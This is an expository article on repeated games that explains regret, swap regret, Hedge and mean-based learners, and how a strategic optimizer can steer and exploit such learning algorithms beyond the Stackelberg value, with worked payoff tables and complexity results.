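# How Strategic Counterparts Can Steer and Exploit Learning Algorithms

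## Repeated games, regret and the two kinds of learner

A learning algorithm for a repeated game is a rule that picks a player's next move from the record of what earlier moves earned. Sellers on eBay, Amazon and Google Ads already leave decisions to algorithms, as Hartline notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). An opponent who knows the rule can accept a poor round now to get better ones later, because each of its moves affects both the current payoff and what the algorithm will do in future rounds. Computer scientists and economists have worked out how much an opponent can gain this way and which algorithms limit the gain. The same questions come up for AI agents that bargain with one another and for models that keep training on user feedback, but the theory starts with games described by small tables of payoffs.

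### The game and the Stackelberg value

One player, the *learner*, chooses its actions with a fixed learning algorithm. The other, the *optimizer*, knows or guesses that algorithm and plans against it. Each has a few actions, and a payoff table gives what both earn for every pair of actions. The table below comes from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019), with one small parameter set to 0.1. The optimizer picks the row and earns the first number in the chosen cell, and the learner picks the column and earns the second.

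| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The two players play this game for $T$ rounds, moving at the same time in each, and each player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs across rounds. A player may randomize using a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each action. A *best response* to the other player's mixed strategy is an action that earns the most on average against it.

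Suppose the optimizer commits to playing Top with probability $p$ in every round, and the learner knows it. Left then earns the learner $0.1p - (1-p)$ on average, Mid earns $1 - 2p$, and Right earns 0. If $p$ is below 1/2, Mid is the best response and the optimizer gets −2. For $p$ between 1/2 and 10/11 the learner prefers Right, and the optimizer gets $2 - 4p$, which is negative throughout that range. Above 10/11 the learner moves to Left and the optimizer gets 0. At exactly 1/2 the learner is indifferent between Mid and Right; by convention such ties go the optimizer's way, and Right again yields 0. So 0 is the most that the optimizer can earn per round by committing to one fixed mixed strategy to which the learner best responds. Economists call this the *Stackelberg value* of the game. In symbols, with $u_O$ for the optimizer's payoff,

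$$V = \max_{\alpha,\, b}\; u_O(\alpha, b) \quad \text{where } b \text{ is a best response to } \alpha .$$

In the table, the optimizer earns 2 when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. No fixed strategy can exploit this outcome, because a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time plays Mid.

### Regret and swap regret

A learner usually knows neither the optimizer's payoffs nor its plans, so it cannot compute a best response in advance. What anyone can do afterwards is compare its earnings with what it might have earned. Write $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the actions that the optimizer and the learner took in round $t$, and $u_L$ for the learner's payoff. The learner's *regret* is

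$$\text{Reg} = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_L(a_t, b) - u_L(a_t, b_t) \,\big],$$

the extra amount that the best single action, played throughout, would have brought. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round goes to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the opponent does. The formula takes the opponent's moves as they were. A strategic opponent would have played differently against a learner that stuck to one action, and regret takes no account of this.

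*Swap regret* puts the learner's record to a harder comparison. Instead of one action for the whole game, it allows a separate substitute for each action, used wherever that action occurred:

$$\text{SwapReg} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_L(a_t, \pi(b_t)) - u_L(a_t, b_t) \,\big],$$

where $\pi$ is any rule that assigns to each action a replacement. A rule that sends every action to the same replacement gives back ordinary regret, so swap regret is always at least as large.

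The gap between them can be wide. Hartline uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6. Over six rounds, the opponent alternates Paper and Scissors while the learner alternates Scissors and Paper.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays | Paper | Scissors | Paper | Scissors | Paper | Scissors | |
| Learner plays | Scissors | Paper | Scissors | Paper | Scissors | Paper | |
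| Learner earns | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | **0** |
| Always Rock | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | **0** |
| Always Paper | −6 | −1 | −6 | −1 | −6 | −1 | **−21** |
| Always Scissors | 1 | −6 | 1 | −6 | 1 | −6 | **−15** |
| Rock in place of each Paper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **6** |

The learner's regret is zero because no single action, played every round, would have beaten its total of 0. But it lost to Scissors every time it played Paper, and would have won all of those rounds by playing Rock instead. Its swap regret is therefore 6, or one point per round, and that average would stay the same if the pattern were repeated for a million rounds. Ordinary regret does not take into account that the learner's losses all came when it played Paper.

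An example of this kind needs at least three actions. Deng and colleagues showed that with two actions, the gain from swapping each for the other equals the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second. If neither of those gains grows in proportion to $T$, their sum cannot either.

### Hedge

Follow the Leader, the obvious learning rule, is to play whichever action has earned the most so far. Like every deterministic rule, it fails badly against a hostile opponent, who can predict the learner's next action and set its payoff to 0 and the payoff of every other action to 1. Over $T$ rounds, the learner earns nothing, while some action that it chose in at most half the rounds would have earned at least $T/2$.

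*Hedge*, also known as multiplicative weights, softens the rule. Let $U_b$ be the total that action $b$ would have earned in the rounds so far, with payoffs between 0 and $h$. In the next round Hedge plays $b$ with probability proportional to

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{U_b/h},$$

where $\varepsilon > 0$ is a learning rate that the designer chooses. Hartline's worked example has two actions, A and B, payoffs of 0 or 1, and $\varepsilon = 1$, so that an action's weight doubles each time it pays.

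| Round | Weights of A and B | Probabilities | Payoffs of A and B | Hedge earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | 0, 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 | 1/3 |

Hedge earns 1.7 in total, while playing either action in every round would earn 2, so its regret is 0.3. In round 4 it still puts two thirds of its weight on A, even though A earned nothing in round 3, because its weights depend on each action's total payoff, which changes slowly.

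A learning rate of 1 makes the arithmetic easy but is far too high for a long game. In general Hedge earns at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times what the best single action earns, minus $(h/\varepsilon)\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of actions. A high rate makes the first loss large and a low rate the second. Setting $\varepsilon = \sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ balances them, and the expected regret per round is then at most

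$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}} .$$

Here $h$ is the width of the payoff range, $k$ the number of actions, $\ln$ the natural logarithm and $T$ the number of rounds. The learner in the first table has three actions and payoffs from −1 to 1 ($h = 2$). After 10,000 rounds, its bound is about 0.04 per round, and halving that takes four times as many rounds. The number of actions has little effect because the bound depends only on its logarithm.

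### How no-regret became the standard

The no-regret guarantee requires no knowledge of the opponent or theory of how the opponent thinks, and James Hannan showed in 1957 that algorithms could achieve it. A player who always best responds also has no regret, so Hartline describes this condition as a lower bound on rationality. The main rival standard is Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. But under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no algorithm can find one in a reasonable time in every two-player game.

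Learning algorithms can reach a looser kind of equilibrium. A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over pairs of actions such that, if a mediator draws a pair and privately tells each player their own action, neither gains by playing a different one. The long-run frequencies of play approach the set of these equilibria when both players' swap regret vanishes. If only their ordinary regret vanishes, the frequencies approach a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria.

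Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, credit Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra with the first no-swap-regret algorithms, in 1997. Foster and Vohra used internal regret, which considers replacing only one action at a time. With $k$ actions, swap regret is at most $k$ times internal regret, so for a fixed $k$ the two vanish together. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gave a simple rule in which a player switches from the current action to each alternative with probability proportional to the regret for not having used that alternative. They proved that play under this rule converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

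Bids in Microsoft's Bing advertising auctions also provided some field evidence, as they were largely consistent with no-regret learning. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) started from that finding in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*. Earlier work on repeated sales had assumed a buyer who reasons fully about how today's bid affects tomorrow's price, but Braverman and colleagues assumed one who just runs a no-regret algorithm, and were the first to ask how a seller should adapt to such a buyer. They found that the seller could take nearly the whole value of the trade against many standard algorithms.

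### Mean-based learners

The property that gave those buyers away has a short definition. Let $\sigma_{b,t}$ be the total that action $b$ would have earned over rounds 1 to $t$. An algorithm is *$\gamma$-mean-based* if, whenever

$$\sigma_{b,t} < \sigma_{b',t} - \gamma T$$

for some other action $b'$, it plays $b$ in round $t$ with probability at most $\gamma$. It is *mean-based* if this holds for some $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, for instance, an action that trails another by more than 50 points gets at most 5% of the probability. The total $\sigma_{b,t}$ includes round $t$ itself, which the learner has not yet seen, and some later papers count only finished rounds. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, proved that the choice alters $\gamma$ only slightly.

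Braverman and colleagues proved that Hedge is mean-based. It plays a trailing action with probability at most the ratio of that action's weight to the leader's, and this ratio falls exponentially as the gap between their totals grows. In the 10,000-round game above, Hedge plays an action that is 1,000 points behind with probability below 1 in 180.

They proved the same for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which adds a random bonus to each action's total and picks the highest, and for EXP3, a relative of Hedge for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. EXP3 divides each observed payoff by the probability of the action that produced it, so its estimated totals are right on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues add Online Gradient Descent and, more broadly, the Follow-the-Regularized-Leader family, which also includes Hedge.

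Tuning matters when feedback is this limited. Durmann and Kleber proved that EXP3 is mean-based when its random exploration fades roughly as $t^{-1/4}$, but their proof does not cover the faster rate, near $t^{-1/2}$, that designers often choose to keep regret low. They also found that when a learner sees only its own payoffs and does not know how long the game will last, no algorithm can be mean-based with a $\gamma$ that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$.

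Durmann and Kleber conclude that being mean-based neither implies nor excludes low regret. Follow the Leader is about as mean-based as an algorithm can be, if one counts finished rounds, but its regret is terrible. Suitably tuned EXP3 is both mean-based and no-regret. Regret measures an algorithm's past performance, whereas the mean-based property constrains its next move, so an optimizer can forecast that move fairly well from a running total for each action.

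### What counts as manipulation

A forecast helps the optimizer only if the optimizer can earn more with it than without it. Without a forecast, the optimizer can simply play the same mixed strategy in every round against any no-regret learner and let the learner find its best response. Deng and colleagues proved that this lets the optimizer earn arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant. An action is redundant if some mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well whatever the optimizer plays. In the first table, playing Top in every round leads the learner to play Left and gives the optimizer a payoff of 0.

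An algorithm is *manipulable* if, in some game, an optimizer that changes its strategy over time earns lastingly more than any fixed strategy would. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, state the opposite property formally. For two players, write $\bar u_O$ for the optimizer's average payoff per round against the algorithm. The algorithm is non-manipulable if, for every payoff function that the optimizer might have,

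$$\sup_{\text{all plans}} \bar u_O \;\le\; \sup_{\text{fixed mixed strategies}} \bar u_O \; + \; o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for an amount that vanishes as $T$ grows.

Hartline's definition instead compares the optimizer's earnings with the Stackelberg value. The two definitions agree for no-regret learners, since such a learner ends up best responding to any fixed strategy. They can disagree about a learner that never adapts, such as one that always plays Right in the first table. Against this learner, the optimizer earns 2 per round by playing Bottom, far above the Stackelberg value of 0, so the learner is manipulable under Hartline's definition. It is non-manipulable under the definition of Collina and colleagues, because the optimizer can earn this much without ever changing its strategy. Non-manipulability in their sense therefore does not protect a learner by itself, and is interesting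 only in combination with low regret.

In two-player games, the algorithms that are both no-regret and non-manipulable are exactly those with no swap regret. Hedge, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader and EXP3 are not among them, and the first table shows a game in which an optimizer can profit from this.

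## How a strategic player exploits a mean-based learner

The optimizer can earn about the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner by playing a fixed strategy. In some games, planning against the learner's algorithm earns almost nothing more, but in the Top/Bottom game of the last section, where the Stackelberg value is 0, a simple plan earns up to 0.9 per round.

### The floor, and games where it is also the ceiling

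The strategy that achieves the Stackelberg value often leaves the learner indifferent between two actions, and a real algorithm may not break the tie in the optimizer's favour. In the Top/Bottom game, playing each row half the time makes Mid and Right equally good for the learner, but Mid gives the optimizer −2. The optimizer can break the tie by playing Top with probability 0.51, so that Right still earns the learner 0 on average but Mid earns −0.02. Every round of Mid then adds 0.02 to the learner's expected regret, so a learner with a total regret of $R$ can play Mid in at most $50R$ rounds. For a no-regret learner, $R$ grows more slowly than $T$, so those rounds become a vanishing share of the game. Playing Top slightly more often lowers the optimizer's own payoff by 0.04 per round.

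Deng and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. Let $\alpha$ be the optimizer's Stackelberg strategy and $b$ the learner's response to it. If $b$ is not redundant, some other strategy $\alpha'$ makes $b$ better than every alternative by a margin $\kappa$. The optimizer plays the blend $(1-\delta)\alpha + \delta\alpha'$. Any action other than $b$ then earns the learner at least $\delta\kappa$ less than $b$ does, while the optimizer gives up only an amount proportional to $\delta$. With a smaller $\delta$, the optimizer gives up less per round, but $b$ has a smaller guaranteed advantage, so the game must be longer for the learner to settle on it.

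In a *constant-sum* game, where the two payoffs in every cell add up to the same number $C$, the optimizer can do no better than this on average. The proof is short. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the mixed strategy that gives each of the optimizer's actions the frequency with which it actually occurred over the $T$ rounds. A no-regret learner earns at least $T\max_b u_L(\bar\alpha, b) - o(T)$, because the best single action would have earned $T\max_b u_L(\bar\alpha, b)$. The optimizer gets what is left of $CT$, which is at most

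$$CT - T\max_b u_L(\bar\alpha, b) + o(T) \;=\; T\min_b u_O(\bar\alpha, b) + o(T) \;\le\; VT + o(T).$$

The last step holds because the learner's best response in such a game always minimizes the optimizer's payoff. So $\min_b u_O(\bar\alpha, b)$ is what the optimizer would earn by committing to $\bar\alpha$, and it cannot earn more than $V$ from any commitment. The order in which the optimizer plays its actions does not enter the calculation.

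The $o(T)$ term still allows the optimizer a small profit. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, distinguish two sources of it in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The first is the time a learner takes to abandon bad actions. Suppose a learner has two actions, a bad one that gives the optimizer a point each time it is played and a good one that gives the optimizer nothing. Hedge starts by playing the bad action half the time. At a learning rate of 0.01, the optimizer collects about 70 points before that action fades out, and halving the rate doubles this total.

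The second source of surplus is the learner's delay in responding to change. It exists even in rock-paper-scissors, where the optimizer's equilibrium mixture leaves the learner no bad action to abandon. If the optimizer varies its play around that mixture, the learner is always slightly behind. This surplus grows with the learning rate and the length of the game. At the usual learning rate, proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, both kinds of surplus grow like $\sqrt{T}$, so a game a hundred times longer yields ten times the surplus, and the amount per round goes to zero. Planning is also easy here, because an optimizer that can compute the learner's current mixed strategy can best-respond to it every round and fall short of the best possible plan by no more than the learner's regret bound.

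### Top first, then Bottom

The constant-sum argument fails when an outcome can be good for the optimizer without being bad for the learner. Bottom against Right is such an outcome in the Top/Bottom game. A learner that expects Bottom plays Mid, so the optimizer needs to play Bottom against a learner whose past record makes Mid look bad.

Deng and colleagues' plan does this in two halves. Suppose that $T = 1{,}000$ and, for now, that the learner uses Follow the Leader and breaks ties in the optimizer's favor. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500. Each Top round adds 0.1 to Left's total and subtracts 1 from Mid's. Each Bottom round subtracts 1 from Left's total and adds 1 to Mid's. Right always gives the learner 0.

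| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner has been playing | Optimizer's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 775 | −225 | −225 | 0 | Right | 450 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 900 |

Left stays ahead for 50 rounds after the switch because of its lead from the first half. Right then leads for the remaining 450 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each of them. Mid is the better reply from round 501 on, but it needs 500 rounds of Bottom to make up its deficit, and the game ends by then.

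The learner has no regret, because no single action would have earned more than its total of 0. It earned 50 in the first half, lost 50 in the next 50 rounds and earned 0 after that, while the final totals of the three actions are −450, 0 and 0. Its swap regret, however, is 450. The optimizer was playing Bottom in every round where the learner played Right, so playing Mid instead would have earned the learner a point each time. A learner with low swap regret cannot keep up this pattern, for reasons given in the next section. The learner also ends with the same total that the Stackelberg outcome would have given it, so in this game the optimizer's gain does not reduce the learner's payoff.

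The optimizer's total depends heavily on when it switches. If it switches after 400 rounds, Mid takes the lead with 200 rounds left, the optimizer loses 2 in each of those rounds, and its total falls to 320. If it switches after 600, it wastes rounds on Top and ends with 680.

Actual no-regret algorithms shift toward the leading action more gradually, which greatly reduces the optimizer's profit in short games. Left's lead over Right never exceeds 50 points in the 1,000-round game, so Hedge, with its learning rate set for that length by the formula in the last section, still plays Right about 30% of the time when the first half ends. The optimizer loses 2 in each of those rounds, and the same plan earns about 260 instead of 900. In a game of a million rounds, with the learning rate set for that length, it earns about 0.87 per round, close to the ideal 0.9. Deng and colleagues' theorem concerns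 this long-run behaviour. They also let the payoff of 0.1 shrink as $T$ grows, so the learner leaves Left sooner after the switch and the optimizer earns close to 1 per round.

The optimizer needs only the payoff table and the number of rounds. It can use the same plan against any mean-based algorithm, without seeing any of the learner's moves.

### The learner's totals as a path to steer

Deng and colleagues generalize this trick into a control problem, like steering a vehicle along a route. A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on the totals of its $N$ actions. These totals are the learner's *state*, a point in $N$-dimensional space that starts at the origin. The space divides into $N$ regions, one for each action, where that action's total is the highest. The learner plays the action whose region contains the state.

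The optimizer moves the state. If it plays the mixed strategy $\alpha_i$ for a fraction $t_i$ of the game, each total changes by $t_i$ times what that action earns against $\alpha_i$, so the state travels in a straight line. One can cut any plan into steps that each stay within a single region. If step $i$ lies in the region of action $b_{j_i}$, the optimizer's average payoff per round is

$$U = \sum_i t_i\, u_O(\alpha_i, b_{j_i}).$$

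$U^*$ is the highest value that any path can reach. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can come arbitrarily close to $U^*$ per round against every mean-based learner with a plan it fixes in advance. No such plan can guarantee more than $U^*$ against all of them.

Two observations simplify the search. First, consecutive steps in the same region can be merged into one without changing the payoff, because only the overall mixture matters while the learner's action stays the same. Second, doubling the length of every step in a path yields twice the payoff in twice the time, and the path still passes through the same regions. Only the route between regions and the points where it crosses their boundaries therefore matter.

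One can find $U^*$ by hand in the Top/Bottom game. Right's total is always 0, so the state depends only on Left's and Mid's totals. While the learner plays Right, each Bottom round earns the optimizer 2 and raises Mid's total by 1, and each Top round does the reverse. The optimizer's earnings there are thus twice the net rise in Mid's total, and they stop when that total reaches 0. The optimizer must therefore first push Mid's total below 0, which it can do without losing points only while the learner plays Left. Ten rounds of Top there lower Mid by 10 and raise Left by 1, and one round of Bottom then brings Left back to 0 and Mid to −9. The next nine rounds of Bottom earn 18. Playing Top for half the game and then Bottom for the other half therefore earns 18 points per 20 rounds, or 0.9 per round, and no other path does better.

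It is easier to calculate how much an optimizer could earn against no-regret learners in general, mean-based or not. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) do this in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The program finds the joint distribution of play that gives the optimizer the highest payoff while leaving the learner without regret. An optimizer can't average more than this against any no-regret learner, and Brown and colleagues construct one against which it earns the full amount. For the Top/Bottom game, the maximum is 22/21, or about 1.05, a little above the 0.9 that mean-based learners concede.

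In other games the mean-based property protects the learner completely. Brown and colleagues give this one, with the optimizer again choosing the row and earning the first number:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 1. If half of all rounds were Down against Second and the other half Up against Third, the optimizer would average 2. The learner would average 1/2 and have no regret, since playing First or Second throughout would have earned it the same. But Third always gives the learner a payoff of 0, so its total soon falls far behind that of the best action, whatever the optimizer does. A mean-based learner therefore rarely plays Third, and the optimizer cannot average more than 1. This shows that a mean-based learner with three actions is not always exploitable. The payoffs must also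 let the optimizer steer the learner into a region that raises the optimizer's average above the Stackelberg value.

Deng and colleagues did not find a method for computing $U^*$ in every game, even a slow one. They conjectured that the best path always takes one of two simple forms. The first starts at the origin and takes at most $N$ steps, each in a different region. The plan in the Top/Bottom game has this form, with one merged step in Left's region and one in Right's. The second is a circuit of at most $N$ steps, each in a different region, that starts at some point $P$ and ends at $\lambda P$ with $\lambda \ge 1$. The optimizer can repeat this circuit at the same or a growing scale for as long as the game lasts.

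If the conjecture is right, it would reduce the search for paths of the first form to a finite problem, because there are finitely many orders of the regions and the best path for a given order solves a linear program. However, the number of orders grows very quickly with $N$. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, who reviewed the field in 2026, note that the control formulation provides no general efficient solution method. Their results neither prove nor refute the conjecture.

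### How hard it is to compute the best plan

The best fixed strategy is easy to compute. For each of the learner's actions, a linear program finds the optimizer's most profitable mixed strategy among those to which that action is a best response, and the optimizer takes the best of the results. The best sequence of moves is much harder to find. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sequence within $cT$ of the best total against Hedge, for some positive constant $c$. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and hardly anyone in the field believes it. Assos and Dagan had shown earlier, with Constantinos Daskalakis, that the optimizer cannot efficiently come within a fixed number of points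 of the best total against Follow the Leader, which is not a no-regret algorithm. That result left open whether the shortfall had to grow with the length of the game.

The proof encodes a travelling salesman problem as a repeated game. Each journey between two cities has a value of 1 or 2, and the aim is to find the tour with the highest total value that visits every city once and returns home. In the game, the optimizer has one action for each journey. The learner has the same actions, plus two "guard" actions for each city.

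Playing a journey about $k$ times makes it the learner's favourite. The optimizer then earns the favourite's value whenever it plays the favourite itself or a journey that starts in the city where the favourite ends. It therefore profits from playing journeys end to end, about $k$ rounds each. The guards prevent it from going back and forth along the most valuable journeys. Each guard starts $k$ points behind and gains 2 points whenever the optimizer arrives in or leaves its city. After about $k$ arrivals or departures, the guard has the highest total, the learner switches to it for good, and the optimizer earns almost nothing more. The most profitable plan therefore follows a tour and earns about $k$ times the tour's value, so an efficient planner could be used to find nearly optimal tours. Marek Karpinski and Richard Schmied had already shown that finding such tours is NP-hard beyond a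 certain accuracy.

The theorem rules out only planners with very high accuracy, which limits what it means in practice. In the basic version of the proof, where the learner starts with a ready-made history, Assos and colleagues show that no efficient planner can always secure more than 1,069/1,070 of the best total. This leaves open whether an efficient planner could always secure 99% of it.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis close much of this gap. Their theorem covers every deterministic mean-based learning rule whose $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough. It holds even if the optimizer may use a mixed strategy in every round and is compared only with the best sequence of unmixed moves. They start from a different problem, finding the largest set of points in a network in which no two are linked. In their game the optimizer "activates" a point and then "harvests" it, much as it plays Top and then Bottom.

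For each point $v$ the learner has a rewarding action, which pays the optimizer 1 per round if the optimizer is harvesting $v$ at the time. The learner also has a neutral action with a total of 0, and alarm actions that pay the optimizer nothing. The plan runs as follows, for some large number $k$:

1. A long setup phase lowers the total of every rewarding action to $-k$ and that of every alarm to $-3k/2$.
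2. The optimizer activates $v$ for $3k/2$ rounds. This lifts the rewarding action for $v$ to $k/2$, ahead of everything else.
3. It harvests $v$ for $k/2$ rounds. Each one earns it about 1 point and lowers the rewarding action by 1, until the total is back at 0 and the next point can have its turn.

Each link between two points has its own alarm, which rises when either point is activated. Activating one point raises the alarm to 0, which is harmless. If the optimizer then activates a linked neighbour, the alarm rises to $3k/2$, above the rewarding action's $k/2$, and the learner plays the alarm instead. So the optimizer can collect the full reward, about $k/2$ per point, only from points with no links between them.

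The harder half of the proof is getting from a profitable plan back to a large unlinked set, because an optimizer can mix activation and harvesting in many ways. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show how to find such a set from the running counts of any sufficiently profitable plan. A good planner would therefore solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard even to approximate. The bounds in their proof imply that no efficient planner can guarantee even a third of the best total in these games.

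These theorems do not make any particular game safe for the learner. The difficult games are specially constructed, with exact payoffs and a size that grows with the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much random noise the payoffs could contain before the result no longer holds. The theorems also concern optimal or near-optimal plans, but an optimizer may be content with any plan that beats the Stackelberg value, and such a plan for the Top/Bottom game can be described in one sentence.

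In small games, the optimizer can compute its best plan exactly. Hedge's next move depends only on how often the optimizer has played each of its actions. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, there are about half a million possible sets of counts, and an ordinary computer can work backwards through all of them to find the best sequence. For a fixed number of optimizer actions, the work grows only as a power of $T$. Researchers have also found efficient plans for auctions, contracts and persuasion that rely on the structure of those games.

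### When the optimizer does not know the learner's payoffs

Every plan so far requires the optimizer to know the learner's payoffs. An optimizer that knows only its own payoffs has to infer the learner's from the learner's behaviour, which can be very slow against a mean-based learner. Brown and colleagues construct games with $M$ optimizer actions and a mean-based no-regret algorithm against which the optimizer needs a number of rounds exponential in $M$ to get near even the Stackelberg value.

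In these games, each optimizer action $a_j$ has a matching learner action $b_j$, and the optimizer earns $j/M$ when the two are played together. Only some matches are genuine, meaning that $b_j$ earns the learner 1 against $a_j$. In the others, $b_j$ earns the learner nothing, and the learner prefers a substitute that is worthless to the optimizer. The optimizer wants the genuine match with the highest $j$, which it can find only by seeing how the learner responds to one action after another.

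The learner also has a safety action for each pair of optimizer actions, which earns it 2/3 whenever the optimizer plays either of the two. These actions hide the learner's preferences. Suppose the optimizer has played $a_i$ for $n_i$ rounds and $a_j$ for $n_j$. Over those rounds, a genuine $b_j$ would have earned the learner $n_j$, and the safety action for the pair would have earned it $\tfrac{2}{3}(n_i + n_j)$. So $b_j$ has the larger total only if $n_j > 2n_i$. The optimizer must therefore play $a_j$ more than twice as often as any other action before the learner reveals its response to $a_j$. Each new test has to be at least twice as long as the longest one before it, and the twentieth takes more than half a million rounds.

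An optimizer can infer the payoffs of a learner with low swap regret much more easily. If the optimizer plays $a_j$ for a while, such a learner cannot keep choosing a safety action that does worse than $b_j$ in those rounds, whatever happened earlier. Brown and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of rounds is then enough in the same games. In games where no best response is too rare to find, a polynomial number is also enough against learners that keep their regret low over every stretch of play as well as over the whole game, because old rounds soon stop affecting their choices. A mean-based learner's long memory lets an optimizer exploit it when its payoffs are known, but also slows an optimizer that has to discover them first.

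More recent work offers partial ways around the problem. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, settle for a *local* optimum, a mixed strategy that no small change would noticeably improve. Because the learner responds to the average of all past play, their optimizer shifts that average a little at a time in a direction that raises its payoff, rather than trying to jump to a distant strategy. When the learner's response changes, the optimizer maps the boundary it has just crossed and checks whether any neighbouring region offers a higher payoff.

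The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game unless the payoffs are arranged in a very unusual way, which a little random noise makes unlikely. But it is exponential in the accuracy the optimizer wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this exponential dependence is unavoidable against Follow the Leader. In round $t$ the average of past play can move only by about $1/t$, so each time the optimizer moves the average a given distance, the total number of rounds played is multiplied by a constant factor. A local optimum may also be much worse than the Stackelberg value, though they show that the two coincide in security games, a well-studied class in which a defender spreads guards over several targets.

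Outside information about the learner can save far more time. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimizer a simulator, a program that predicts the learner's next mixed strategy from any history of play. The optimizer can test the simulator on invented histories, whereas each experiment on the real learner adds to its only history. If the simulator has low regret and leads to a strategy within $\delta$ of the Stackelberg value, the optimizer can come within $\delta + \varepsilon$ of that value after a polynomial number of rounds, even counting its sessions with the simulator.

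When each side has two actions, Handina and colleagues have a simple test for whether the optimizer can trust a predicted payoff table. If the table implies that the optimizer should play its first action 70% of the time, the optimizer tries playing it slightly more and slightly less often. If the learner responds differently in the two cases, the true tipping point must lie between those two frequencies, and the prediction is good enough to use.

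This can fail in larger games. Handina and colleagues prove that if the learner may be any no-regret learner, no algorithm can always earn close to the Stackelberg value when the prediction is accurate and also keep the optimizer's own regret low when it is not. Even against learners that adapt quickly, confirming a predicted strategy in some games takes a number of rounds proportional to the product of the two players' numbers of actions, so the optimizer might as well have searched for the strategy without the prediction. In a simulated contest between park rangers and elephant poachers, however, their algorithm benefited from a correct prediction of the poachers' payoffs and fell back on a no-regret rule when the prediction was wrong.

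## Why learners with low swap regret resist

In the Top/Bottom game, the optimizer's two-phase plan earned 900 points in 1,000 rounds and left the learner with a swap regret of 450. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can sustain this kind of profit only if the learner's swap regret is large. If the learner's average swap regret goes to zero, no plan lets the optimizer keep earning more than the Stackelberg value per round. The proof consists mostly of sorting the rounds into groups.

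### Sorting the rounds by the learner's action

For each action $b$ that the learner played, let $T_b$ be the number of rounds in which it played $b$, and let $\alpha^b$ be the mixed strategy that plays each of the optimizer's actions with its frequency in those rounds. Because the learner always played $b$ in these rounds, both players' average payoffs over them are what they would have been if the optimizer had committed to $\alpha^b$ and the learner had replied with $b$.

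If $b$ is a best response to $\alpha^b$, the Stackelberg value $V$ already takes this pair into account, so the optimizer averaged at most $V$ in the group. If $b$ is not a best response, some other action would have earned the learner more. Write $\rho_b$ for that shortfall per round. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each group, so it adds up all the shortfalls:

$$\text{SwapReg} = \sum_b \rho_b\, T_b .$$

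For a learner with no swap regret, this sum grows more slowly than $T$. A group whose shortfall stays above some fixed amount therefore makes up a negligible share of the game as $T$ grows. In the other groups the optimizer averages at most $V$, so its total is at most $VT + o(T)$.

The optimizer's plan against Follow the Leader produces two groups:

| Learner's action | Rounds | Optimizer's moves in them | Best response | Learner's shortfall per round | Optimizer's average |
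|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 550 | 500 Top, 50 Bottom | Left or Right | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 450 | 450 Bottom | Mid | 1 | 2 |

The optimizer makes its whole profit in the second group, where the learner's action is not a best response.

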